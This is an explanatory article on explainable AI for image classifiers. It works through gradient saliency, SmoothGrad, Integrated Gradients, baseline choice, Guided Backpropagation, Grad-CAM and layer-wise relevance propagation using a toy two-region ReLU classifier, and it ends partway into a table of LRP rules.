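# Explaining the decisions of non-linear image classifiers: methods, tests and what the explanations reveal

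## What an image classifier computes and what an explanation must answer

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "horse" or "ship". Engineers use classifiers in image search, robotics and medical imaging. A classifier learns to tell the classes apart from example pictures during training, instead of following rules written by a programmer. It is often very accurate, but it outputs a label and a number, and the millions of multiplications behind that number mean little to a human reader. Explainable AI, or XAI, is the research field that tries to make such decisions understandable. For images, its most common product is a heatmap, a picture that gives each pixel or region a number for its part in the classifier's output.

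### From pixels to a score

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of them, because each pixel has one number each for red, green and blue. The classifier in a lecture by Krishna (2025) is a function that takes these 3,072 numbers and returns ten scores, one per class. A score is the number a classifier computes for a class before making a decision. To decide, a classifier picks the class with the highest score or, if there is only one class to detect, checks whether its score passes a threshold.

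The simplest function of this kind is linear. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias. Lecture slides from Stanford (2025) work through a toy image of four pixels with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "dog" are 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0, and the bias is 3.2, so the dog score is

84 + 300.3 + 50.4 + 0 + 3.2 = 437.9.

The "cat" score, with its own weights, comes to −96.8 and the "ship" score to about 61, so the classifier picks "dog".

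This sum already explains the decision. Each pixel contributes its weight times its value, regardless of the other pixels' values. The pixel with value 231 contributed 300.3 to the dog score, and the last pixel contributed nothing. In the cat score, the pixel with value 231 has a weight of −0.5 and contributes −115.5, so it counts as evidence against that class.

Even so, the products describe the computation and do not establish that a pixel carries information about the class. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives an example with two measurements. The first, x₁ = s + d, mixes the signal s with a disturbance d, and the second, x₂ = d, contains only the disturbance. The best classifier computes x₁ − x₂, which recovers s exactly. Both weights have the same size, though x₂ on its own is useless for predicting s. Statisticians call a variable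 like x₂ a suppressor. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, suggest that lighting and weather could be suppressors in photographs.

### Layers, filters and patches

Linear classifiers are easy to interpret but poor at recognizing objects. They have only one template per class. Johnson (2019) notes in a lecture that the template for "horse" has two heads, because it has to cover both horses that face left and horses that face right.

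Neural networks get around this by stacking layers of small computing units, or neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights, adds them up with a bias, and passes the sum through a non-linear function. This function is usually the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a non-linear function, the stacked layers would be equivalent to one linear layer.

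Most image classifiers of the past decade are convolutional networks. Each neuron connects only to a small region of the previous layer (Boston University lecture slides, 2024), and neurons at different positions share the same weights. In effect, the network slides a small learned filter over the image and records its response at each position in a grid called a feature map. Later layers apply further filters to the feature maps of earlier ones. *Convolutional Neural Networks*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, explains that this design makes use of the fact that nearby pixels tend to be related, whereas a fully connected network ignores which pixels are near each other and would do about as well if someone shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way.

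The vision transformer (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020, *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*) builds in much less of this structure. It cuts the image into square patches, turns each into a vector, and adds a code for its position. Each patch's vector then takes in information from all the others through attention, a weighted average whose weights depend on what the patches contain. The network computes the class scores from an extra vector that gathers information from the patches. The paper's three versions have between 86 million and 632 million adjustable numbers. The network has to learn nearly all spatial relations from data, so it did worse than convolutional networks of similar size when trained on about a million images, but matched or beat them when trained on 14 million to 300 million.

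An older family of classifiers uses a bag-of-words model, which computes descriptions of many small image regions, matches them against a vocabulary of typical regions ("visual words"), and summarizes how strongly each word occurs. A kernel classifier then compares this summary with those of stored training images, using a similarity function called a kernel, and adds up the weighted similarities. These models were still common in 2015, when Bach, Binder and colleagues set out to explain them alongside neural networks in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*.

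A network gets its weights from labelled images. During training, a program repeatedly computes the scores for some images, measures how far they are from the correct labels, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Developers keep some labelled images out of training and report accuracy, the share of these held-out images that the network labels correctly. CIFAR-10, for instance, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. On ImageNet, which has 1.3 million images and 1,000 classes, the best vision transformer from Dosovitskiy and colleagues reached 88.55% accuracy.

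Accuracy measures whether the labels are right, not how the network arrived at them. In *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) therefore treat explanation as part of validation, which must check that high accuracy does not come from artifacts in the data.

### The two-region classifier

A very small classifier is enough to show why non-linearity puts an end to reading contributions from weights. Suppose that a photograph has only two regions of interest: a horse, and a source tag, which is a line of text in the corner naming the photographer. Let h be 1 if the horse region is visible and 0 if something masks it, and let t do the same for the tag. The score for "horse" is

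f = 1 − ReLU(1 − 0.6h − 0.9t),

and the decision is "horse" from 0.7 up. This is a neural network with a single hidden neuron, modelled on a real horse classifier that relied on such a tag.

| Horse (h) | Tag (t) | 1 − 0.6h − 0.9t | Score f | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | not horse |
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | not horse |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | horse |
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | horse |

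The classifier misses a horse without a tag and predicts a horse when only the tag is present. The decision to explain is in the last row, where both regions are visible.

The horse region adds 0.6 to the score when the tag is absent but only 0.1 when the tag is present, because the tag alone brings the score to 0.9 and the ReLU stops it from rising above 1. Likewise, the tag adds 0.9 without the horse and 0.4 with it. In a linear classifier with the score 0.6h + 0.9t, each region would have one fixed contribution, and the full image would score 1.5. In the non-linear classifier, the effect of one region depends on the other, so a region's contribution can't be read from the weights as a single number.

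In a real network, the same thing happens at a vast number of neurons. For any fixed pattern of zero and non-zero ReLUs, the whole network is linear, but the pattern changes from image to image. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) note in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* that, in the worst case, the number of places where the network switches from one linear piece to another grows exponentially with the number of layers.

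### What someone may want to know

"Why did it say horse?" can be a request for several kinds of information, and the two-region classifier gives a different answer to each.

**Which pixels mattered for this image?** An attribution method assigns a number to every pixel or region, usually shown as a heatmap. According to *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026), a pixel's importance only has meaning relative to what counts as "missing", so methods compare the image with a baseline such as an all-black picture. Many also require the numbers to add up to the difference between the classifier's scores for the image and the baseline. For the two-region classifier, the natural baseline has both regions masked and scores 0, which leaves a total of 1 to distribute. The user chooses the baseline. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey such methods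 and conclude that none is free of assumptions.

**What would change the decision?** The answer is a counterfactual, a changed version of the input that receives a different decision. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) describes counterfactuals as answers to "why not" questions. Masking the tag lowers the score from 1 to 0.6 and flips the decision, whereas masking the horse lowers it only to 0.9 and leaves the decision unchanged. The horse region still matters to the score, since alone it gives 0.6. For a car detector, Montavon and colleagues similarly distinguish what makes an image a car from what would make it more or less of a car.

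**What does the model respond to in general?** For the two-region classifier, the table is a full answer. For a large network, researchers look for images that produce the highest possible score for a class, or identify properties such as "striped" that parts of the network respond to. *Explaining Explanations* (2018) compares this work to explaining a program's data structures, and compares explaining why one input led to one output to following the program as it runs.

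**Has the model learned the intended task?** The two-region classifier has not, but a test may fail to show this. If every horse photograph in a collection has a tag and no other photograph does, only the first and last rows of the table occur, so the classifier's accuracy is 100%.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, deliberately produced a milder version of this. They placed a translucent watermark on 80% of dog pictures and 20% of cat pictures and trained convolutional networks to tell the two apart. They measured how often a network ranked a random picture of one class above a random picture of the other, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The networks scored 0.92 on test pictures watermarked in the same proportions, compared with 0.90 for networks trained and tested without watermarks. Their score fell to 0.79 on test pictures where the watermark appeared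 equally often on cats and dogs, so a developer with only the first test set would have preferred the worse model.

This last question also differs from the others in requiring information from outside the network. Anyone who has the network can mask a region and recompute the score, but the network does not contain the information that tags have nothing to do with horses. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, sorts explanatory questions into those about the data, the model and single decisions, and argues that answering any of them correctly requires a causal model, an account of what produces what. For the network's own computation, that account exists in principle because the network is the mechanism, but it is harder to give one for the world the photographs came from.

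### One decision or the whole model

Researchers call an explanation local if it concerns one decision and global if it describes the model as a whole. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) associates global explanations with developers and validators, who care about general behaviour, and local ones with the operators of a system and the people it affects. *Finding Uncommon Ground* (2025) adds that non-experts mostly ask for a local explanation when a decision surprises them, so they want to know why the system did not give the answer they expected.

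Global explanations can quickly become too large. The table for two regions has four rows, and each additional region doubles the number of rows. A standard input image for ImageNet classifiers has 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176. An alternative is to provide the complete network and its training data. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025) points out that this would be complete but incomprehensible, and that any explanation a person can follow has to simplify and is therefore only approximately correct.

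Post-hoc methods analyse a trained classifier without changing it. A self-explaining model is instead built so that its decision can be read from its own computation, for example by adding up separate scores for separate parts of the input. This avoids the risk that an explanation misdescribes the classifier, but Samek and colleagues note that it is of limited help for understanding a black-box model that already exists. A readable substitute would have to match that model on every possible input. Haufe and colleagues add that the suppressor problem also affects readable models, since it appears even in a linear classifier with two weights.

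### Splitting the score over pixels

Bach and colleagues gave an early and influential statement of what a post-hoc explanation of an image classifier should do. They put the lack of interpretability down to the non-linear steps between the pixels and the output, and saw this as a considerable drawback because it keeps experts from verifying a classification. A bare yes or no, they argued, is of limited value to someone who needs to know where in the image something occurs or how it is structured. Their aim was to verify the reasoning behind a decision by splitting the score over the pixels:

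f(x) ≈ R₁ + R₂ + … + R_V,

where x is the image, V is the number of pixels and R_d is the share of pixel d. A positive share is evidence for the class and a negative share is evidence against it. The classifier itself stays as it is, and nobody has to mark by hand where the object is.

In their setup, the decision changes at a score of zero, so the shares explain how far the image's score is from the point of greatest uncertainty. In the two-region classifier, that point is 0.7, and the fully masked image scores 0. Distributing the whole score of 1 is therefore a different task from distributing the 0.3 by which the image exceeds the threshold.

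The formula also does not determine the shares. Bach and colleagues stated that many ways of splitting a score satisfy such a sum, and that some of them are meaningless. In the two-region classifier, starting from the masked image, uncovering the horse first raises the score by 0.6 and leaves 0.4 for the tag, while uncovering the tag first raises it by 0.9 and leaves 0.1 for the horse. Both splits add up to 1, and the definition of f gives no reason to prefer either.

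## Computing heatmaps from gradients

A score can be split over the pixels in many ways that add up correctly, so a method needs another rule to choose among them. Many methods start from the gradient, the list of the score's partial derivatives with respect to each pixel value. Each derivative is the rate at which the score changes as that value increases and the others stay fixed.

Software for training neural networks already computes gradients by backpropagation. In training, backpropagation starts from the error and works back through the layers, multiplying local derivatives, to find how each weight affects the error. For a heatmap, it starts from the score of one class and continues back to the pixels, leaving the weights unchanged. One forward and one backward pass give the derivative of that score with respect to every pixel.

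### The gradient as an explanation

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, proposed explaining a single decision with the gradient of the class probability. A large entry in the gradient marks a feature that strongly influences the decision for inputs near the one being explained, and its sign gives the direction of that influence. One test used 16-by-16-pixel images of handwritten twos and eights. The classifier, a kernel support vector machine, does not output probabilities, so they fitted a smooth probabilistic model to its predicted labels. The model and the classifier disagreed on 2% of the test images. For several twos, the gradient highlighted the missing strokes that would turn the digit into an eight.

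Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to a deep convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They started from a linear classifier, where the size of a weight shows how much a pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given image I₀ a linear function approximates its score:

S(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w is the gradient of S at I₀.

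A saliency map shows, at each pixel, the largest absolute value among the three colour entries of w.

A heatmap of gradients shows how sensitive the score is to a small change in each pixel, which differs from how much each pixel contributed to the score. In the linear "dog" classifier, the third pixel has the largest gradient, with a weight of 2.1, but it contributed only 50.4 to the score, while the second pixel contributed 300.3.

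In the two-region classifier, suppose that h and t can also take values between 0 and 1, for regions that are partly faded. When only the horse is visible, the gradient is 0.6 for the horse and 0.9 for the absent tag. The gradient correctly shows that increasing t would raise the score fastest, but it is wrong as an explanation of where the present score of 0.6 came from.

### Saturation and noise

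When both regions are visible, both derivatives are 0 even though the score is 1. The hidden neuron's input is −0.5, so its ReLU outputs zero, and a tiny change to either region leaves the input negative and the output at zero. Researchers call this saturation. The score has levelled off, so the gradient no longer reflects the evidence that raised the score.

Baehrens and colleagues had already suggested using second derivatives when the first derivative is zero because the input sits at the top of a smooth peak. Second derivatives show which direction matters most, but not which way to move along it. On a flat stretch like the one in the two-region classifier, they are zero too.

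Large networks also saturate. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) plots the output of Inception V4, a convolutional network, as an image fades in from a baseline. The score for the correct class rises early and then hardly changes.

Gradient maps are also noisy, with bright pixels scattered over parts of the image that look irrelevant. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) suspected that this scatter came from sharp local fluctuations in the derivatives, though they allowed that it might accurately show what the network computes. When they gradually altered a photograph by an amount too small for a person to see, the derivatives for one pixel fluctuated sharply, although the network classified every intermediate image correctly. The derivatives at any one image may therefore be partly arbitrary, since they can differ greatly for another image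 that looks the same.

### Gradient times input and SmoothGrad

A simple remedy for the confusion of sensitivity with contribution is to multiply each derivative by the pixel's value:

Rᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ.

In a linear classifier, multiplying each input value by its gradient gives weight times value. In the two-region classifier with only the horse visible, this method assigns 0.6 to the horse and 0 to the tag, correctly splitting the score of 0.6. With both regions visible, it assigns each region 1 × 0 = 0, so it does not solve the saturation problem.

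The product of the gradient and the image looks sharper than the gradient alone, but Smilkov and colleagues warn that some of the sharpness may come from the image, because an edge in the image can appear in the product even if the gradient has no edge there. A pixel with the value 0 also always gets a heatmap value of 0. If 0 encodes black, the heatmap can never highlight a black ball on a white background.

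SmoothGrad, the method that Smilkov and colleagues proposed, addresses the noise. It adds random noise to the image n times, computes a gradient map for each noisy copy, and averages the maps:

M̂(x) = (1/n) × [M(x + ε₁) + … + M(x + εₙ)],

where M is the gradient map and each ε is normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. On ImageNet photographs, noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values gave the clearest pictures, and there was little visible change beyond 50 copies.

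In the two-region classifier, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 on h and t pushes the hidden neuron's input above zero in about 18% of the copies. The derivatives are 0.6 and 0.9 in those copies and 0 in the others, so the averages are about 0.11 for the horse and 0.16 for the tag. The map is no longer empty, but its two values add up to about 0.27 instead of 1. They also depend heavily on the noise, because SmoothGrad overcomes saturation only when the noise is large enough to move some copies out of the flat region. At a standard deviation of 0.2, the upper end of the range that worked on photographs, the averages shrink to about 0.006 and 0.009.

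Smilkov and colleagues had no correct heatmaps to compare with, so they judged the maps by eye on a sample of 200 images. They also found that how a map is drawn matters a lot. Derivatives are negative for a dark ball on a bright background and positive for a white ball on a dark one, so taking absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet. A few extreme pixels can leave the rest of the map almost black. Capping their values, for instance at the 99th percentile, prevents this.

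### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with saturation by using the gradients along the whole path from a baseline to the image. Their example of the problem, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), has the same shape as the two-region classifier. It rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 2, but its gradient at x = 2 is zero.

Their method, Integrated Gradients, fades the image in from the baseline x′ along a straight line and accumulates the gradients on the way:

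IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the full image. A program replaces the integral with an average over m evenly spaced points. The following values are for the two-region classifier, using five points and a baseline with both regions masked.

| α | Score | Derivative for horse | Derivative for tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
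| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The averages are 0.36 and 0.54, which add up to 0.9. Twenty points give 0.39 and 0.585, or 0.975 in total. The score reaches 1 when α is 2/3, so the exact values are 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4 for the horse and 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6 for the tag, which add up to 1.

The sum has to be 1, the difference between the two scores, because Integrated Gradients satisfies the adding-up requirement, an axiom called completeness. Comparing the computed sum with this total is therefore a way to check the approximation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct total, and they advise adding points if the error is larger.

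Completeness is one of several axioms in the argument for the method. Sensitivity requires that if the image and the baseline differ in a single input and receive different scores, that input gets a non-zero attribution. The plain gradient violates this requirement in the flat example. Sensitivity also requires that an input the function does not depend on gets zero attribution. Implementation invariance requires that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions, since training can arrive at different weights that compute the same function. Linearity requires that if a network is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.

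Path methods accumulate gradients along a route from the baseline to the image. A theorem from economics, about sharing a project's cost among its users, shows that path methods and averages of them over several routes are the only methods that always satisfy completeness, the second part of sensitivity, implementation invariance and linearity. These axioms still allow different heatmaps. A route may fade in one region completely before the other, so the two splits found by uncovering the horse and the tag in either order, 0.6 to 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.9, both satisfy the axioms.

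Sundararajan and colleagues use a further axiom, symmetry, to select the straight line. Symmetry requires two inputs to get equal attributions if they are interchangeable in the function and have equal values in both the image and the baseline. The straight line is the only single path that guarantees this for every function. The horse and the tag have different weights and so are not interchangeable, which means their split of 0.4 to 0.6 comes from a path chosen to satisfy symmetry for other functions.

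Averages over several paths can also satisfy symmetry. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of zero and inputs of 1 and 3, Integrated Gradients assigns the whole result to x₁, while averaging over the two orders in which the inputs can be changed from the baseline assigns half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two "somewhat subjective". Sarpong and Commey conclude that the uniqueness results strengthen the case for Integrated Gradients but that the method still depends on assumptions, because each result fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

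The straight-line path changes all pixels at the same rate, and gradients along it can leave noise in the background. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) proposes a path that adapts to the image and reveals the least important features first. In its example image of a flower pot, this path leaves less noise outside the pot.

### Choosing a baseline

For image classifiers, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image as the baseline. Its score is usually close to zero, so the attributions roughly add up to the score of the image being explained. A person would also see a black image as the absence of a signal. A low score alone is not enough, because someone could slightly alter a photograph of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" becomes zero. If that photograph were the baseline, its features could show up in the heatmap.

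A black baseline gives black pixels no importance, even when they affect the network's output, because the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) in the formula is zero for any pixel that has the same value in the image and the baseline. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* finds no highlighting on the black parts of a killer whale in a photograph. A white baseline has the same effect on white pixels, and a green baseline on green pixels.

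The same thing happens in the two-region classifier if the baseline already contains the tag. The score then rises only from 0.9 to 1, so the horse receives 0.1 and the tag receives nothing. This result is correct as a comparison with that baseline, but it would mislead a reader who took it as a list of everything the classifier uses.

Several replacements avoid a single colour, and each has its own cost. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compares four:

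- The valid image that differs most from the original never matches it in colour, but it contains a lot of information about the original and so represents missing information poorly.
- A blurred copy of the image looks like missing information to a person, but gives little weight to pixels that resemble their neighbours.
- An image of random pixels has no fixed colour, although some pixels will match the original by chance.
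- The original image plus random noise has the same weakness.

A user can reduce these chance matches by averaging over many baselines. Expected gradients generalizes this approach. It draws a baseline x′ from a chosen collection of images and a random α between 0 and 1, computes (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, and averages the results over many draws. The collection often consists of training images. The user then has to choose a collection instead of a single image, and *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) argues that expected gradients often overstate the importance of irrelevant background. *Attribution in Scale and Space* (2020) describes a simpler compromise, averaging the results for a black and a white baseline, and proposes a variant that needs no separate baseline.

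### Altered backward passes

Another group of methods changes the backward pass. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to see which patterns in an image activate a given neuron. They keep that neuron's output, set the others in its layer to zero, and send the signal down through a deconvolutional network, which runs the layers in reverse. At each layer, this network undoes the pooling, then applies a ReLU and the layer's filters, flipped horizontally and vertically.

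Pooling keeps only the largest response in each small neighbourhood, so the forward pass has to record where each maximum was. These records are called switches. In one case, the projections showed that a feature map responded to grass in the background, although the image patches that most strongly activated it seemed to have little in common. Zeiler and Fergus also used the projections to redesign the network.

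Simonyan and colleagues showed that this procedure is the ordinary gradient computation except at the ReLUs. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) combined the two ReLU rules into Guided Backpropagation. Their network had no pooling and therefore no switches, and the deconvolutional method produced no recognizable pictures from its upper layers, while Guided Backpropagation produced sharp ones. In the table, z is the ReLU's input in the forward pass, and R is the signal that reaches the ReLU from above in the backward pass.

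| Rule | Passes R through if | Result with only the horse visible (horse, tag) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | z > 0 | 0.6, 0.9 |
| Deconvolutional network | R > 0 | 0, 0 |
| Guided Backpropagation | z > 0 and R > 0 | 0, 0 |

Both altered rules give zero here because the two-region classifier's hidden neuron lowers the score. The neuron therefore receives a backward signal of −1, and both rules block negative signals. They also give zero for the other three rows of the classifier's table.

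*Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) applies a variant of Guided Backpropagation to a network that detects a photograph's orientation. It states that a pixel stands out in the heatmap only if some path connects it to the output through active neurons, with a positive derivative at every step. The heatmap therefore omits evidence that works by switching off an opposing neuron.

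The sharpness of Guided Backpropagation maps is a weak reason to trust them. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) obtained nearly the same map for "cat" as for "dog" from a photograph of both animals. Smilkov and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation produced the sharpest maps of the methods they compared but was the worst at separating two classes in one image. Replacing the weights of the network's upper layers with random numbers also changes the maps little.

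### Class activation maps and Grad-CAM

The methods so far carry the calculation all the way down to the pixels. Class activation mapping, or CAM, stops at the last feature maps, whose filters often respond to whole objects or parts of objects but still keep a rough record of position. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used networks that average each of these feature maps into one number, multiply it by a weight for the class, and add up the products. The order of averaging and adding makes no difference to the score, so the same weights can combine the maps position by position:

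M(x, y) = w₁f₁(x, y) + w₂f₂(x, y) + …,

where fₖ(x, y) is the response of filter k at position (x, y) and wₖ is its weight for the class. A program then enlarges this small grid to the size of the image. For a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part and the map for "palace" the flat lower part.

CAM requires this particular ending. For common networks, Zhou and colleagues had to remove the last layers, add the averaging step and retrain, and accuracy mostly fell by one or two percentage points. Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju and colleagues, removes the requirement by computing the weights from gradients:

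αₖ = average over all positions of ∂S/∂Aₖ, and heatmap = ReLU(α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …),

where S is the class score and Aₖ is feature map k. If a network does end in the averaging step, the αₖ equal the CAM weights up to a constant factor.

Suppose a network turns a photograph of a horse pulling a cart into two final feature maps, each with 2 by 2 cells. The first map's filter responds to horses and the second's to wheels, and the "horse" score is the average of the first map minus the average of the second. Raising any one cell of the horse map by 1 raises the score by 0.25, and raising any one cell of the wheel map by 1 lowers it by 0.25. The weights of the two maps are therefore 0.25 and −0.25.

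| Cell | Horse filter | Wheel filter | Weighted sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Upper right | 4 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Lower left | 0 | 3 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Lower right | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The weighted sums add up to 1, which is the score (2 − 1). The ReLU then removes the lower left cell, where the wheel is, because Grad-CAM is meant to show only support for the class. Selvaraju and colleagues found that without this step the heatmaps sometimes also covered other objects. But the remaining values add up to 1.75, so the finished heatmap no longer divides up the score. For a "cart" score with the opposite signs, only the lower left cell would remain.

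Grad-CAM also takes its gradient at the actual image, so saturation can affect it. If h and t were the last feature maps of the two-region classifier, both weights would be zero when both regions are visible, and the heatmap would be empty.

Grad-CAM's heatmaps are easy to read because they consist of a few smooth patches. Many networks end in a grid of only 7 by 7 cells, so each number in the heatmap covers 32 by 32 pixels of a standard image. In a photo of a cat, the heatmap can show that the cat's region mattered, but not whether its stripes or its ears did. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore also multiply the enlarged heatmap by the Guided Backpropagation picture, which brings out the stripes. Because this detail comes from Guided Backpropagation, the combined picture has the same faults as that method.

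A vision transformer has one vector per image patch instead of convolutional feature maps. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) describe the usual adaptation, which is to leave out the extra vector used for the class scores, arrange the patch vectors in a grid that matches their positions in the image, and treat the values of each vector entry across the grid as a feature map. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a standard image gives a grid of 14 by 14 cells. The user must also choose an earlier point in the network than usual, because after the last block the score depends only on the extra vector, so the gradient for the patch vectors is zero.

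The adaptation fails on some newer designs. EfficientViT replaces standard attention with linear attention, which needs less computation. Nishankar and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's highlights on two versions of EfficientViT scattered to the corners and the background. The network still had a 7-by-7 grid, but the strength of its features varied much less from place to place than in a transformer that computes attention within small windows. This makes it harder to tell from a position in the grid which part of the photograph the evidence came from.

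### Access, cost and resolution

All of these methods need a backward pass, or at least access to the last feature maps and their weights, so they don't work for a classifier that only returns scores over the internet. One way around this is to fit a smooth stand-in for the classifier, as Baehrens and colleagues did, but the explanation then describes the stand-in rather than the classifier, and fitting one to inputs with thousands of pixels takes care.

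With access to the network, cost and resolution differ as follows.

| Method | Forward and backward passes | Smallest unit shown | Horse, tag (both visible) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, or gradient times input | 1 | Pixel | 0, 0 |
| SmoothGrad | About 50 | Pixel | 0.11, 0.16 (noise 0.5) |
| Integrated Gradients | 20 to 300 | Pixel | 0.4, 0.6 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 1 | Pixel | 0, 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 1, with the backward pass only partial | Cell of the last feature maps | 0, 0 |

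In tests by Nishankar and colleagues, Integrated Gradients took about 0.5 seconds per image and Grad-CAM about 0.025 seconds. This difference hardly matters when examining one disputed decision, but it does matter to a developer who wants heatmaps for a million training images.

Grad-CAM is a reasonable first choice for finding out which of several well-separated objects, such as a horse and a tag in the far corner, supports a class. Small structures need a method that gives pixel-level detail. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The attributions fell on a few pixels that appeared to be lesions, and were positive around the edge of each lesion and negative inside it. A Grad-CAM cell 32 pixels wide could merge these positive and negative values into one number.

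## Passing the score back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts from the classifier's score, whereas gradient methods have to derive each pixel's contribution from the effect of small changes. LRP divides the score among the neurons of the last hidden layer, then divides their shares among the neurons in the layer below, and continues until every pixel has a share. The share of a neuron or pixel is called its relevance.

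*Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) compares a gradient map with an LRP heatmap for a photograph of a scooter. The LRP heatmap highlights only the parts that look like a scooter, while the gradient map also highlights the empty street.

### Conservation and messages

LRP has one main constraint, conservation. The relevance in every layer must add up to the score:

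f(x) = sum over the last hidden layer = … = sum over the pixels.

To meet it, Bach and colleagues send messages backward along the network's connections. In the forward pass, input i contributes zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ to neuron j, its activation times the weight. In the backward pass, the neuron's relevance Rⱼ goes to its inputs in the same proportions:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ,

where zⱼ is the sum of all contributions to neuron j, including the bias. The relevance of an input is the sum of the messages from all the neurons it feeds into. If a neuron has positive relevance, an input that worked against the neuron's total gets negative relevance. The rule never uses the slope of the activation function, so it also works for functions with jumps.

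Conservation alone does not guarantee a sensible heatmap, as Bach and colleagues show with a linear classifier. Suppose that two pixels contribute 3 and −1 to a score of 2. Dividing the score in proportion to the absolute sizes of the contributions gives 1.5 and 0.5. These shares add up to 2, but this formula gives every pixel the same sign as the score, so the second pixel looks like evidence for the class. A better formula gives each pixel its own contribution plus an equal part of any bias, which here means 3 and −1.

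Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, add two cruder examples that conserve the score. One gives every pixel the same relevance, and the other gives all of it to the first pixel in the image. Montavon and colleagues conclude that nobody can write down every property a meaningful heatmap should have, so the choice of algorithm has to supply part of the definition.

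### Bag-of-words classifiers

LRP works on any computation that runs in steps, even if the steps aren't layers of neurons. So Bach and colleagues could also use it to explain bag-of-words classifiers, which compare an image's counts of visual words with those of stored training images.

The first step is to divide the score among the visual words. This division is exact for kernels that compare two images one word at a time and add up the results, such as the histogram intersection kernel, which takes the smaller of the two values for each word. For other smooth kernels, it is an approximation based on derivatives.

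The method then divides each word's relevance among the image regions in proportion to how strongly each region matched the word. A word that matches nothing in the image can still affect the score if stored images contain it, so the method divides that word's relevance equally among all regions. Finally, it spreads each region's relevance evenly over the region's pixels and, where regions overlap, sums the contributions to each pixel.

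In one test, the classifier had learned to distinguish image tiles that contained a polygon from tiles with only circles or nothing. The heatmap was positive near polygons, slightly negative near circles and close to zero elsewhere, although the training labels never gave the position of a shape. The relevance extended beyond the edges of the shapes because the regions were up to 36 pixels wide and the last step does not account for where in a region the evidence lies.

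### Rules for neural networks

The basic rule becomes unstable when large positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. The sum zⱼ is then close to zero, and dividing by it produces huge messages of opposite sign. Researchers have proposed several modified rules to deal with this. The table shows their results for a neuron with no bias, a relevance of 1, and three inputs that contribute 3, 1 and −3.

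| Rule | Change to the basic rule | Relevance of the inputs | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None | 3, 1, −3 | 1 |
| Epsilon (ε = 0.25) | Moves the denominator away from zero by ε | 2.4, 0.8, −2.4 | 0.8 |
| Alpha-beta (α = 2, β = 1) | Divides α among the positive and −β among the negative contributions | 1.5, 0.5, −1 | 1 |
| Alpha-beta (α = 1, β = 0), or z⁺ | Uses positive contributions only | 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 1 |
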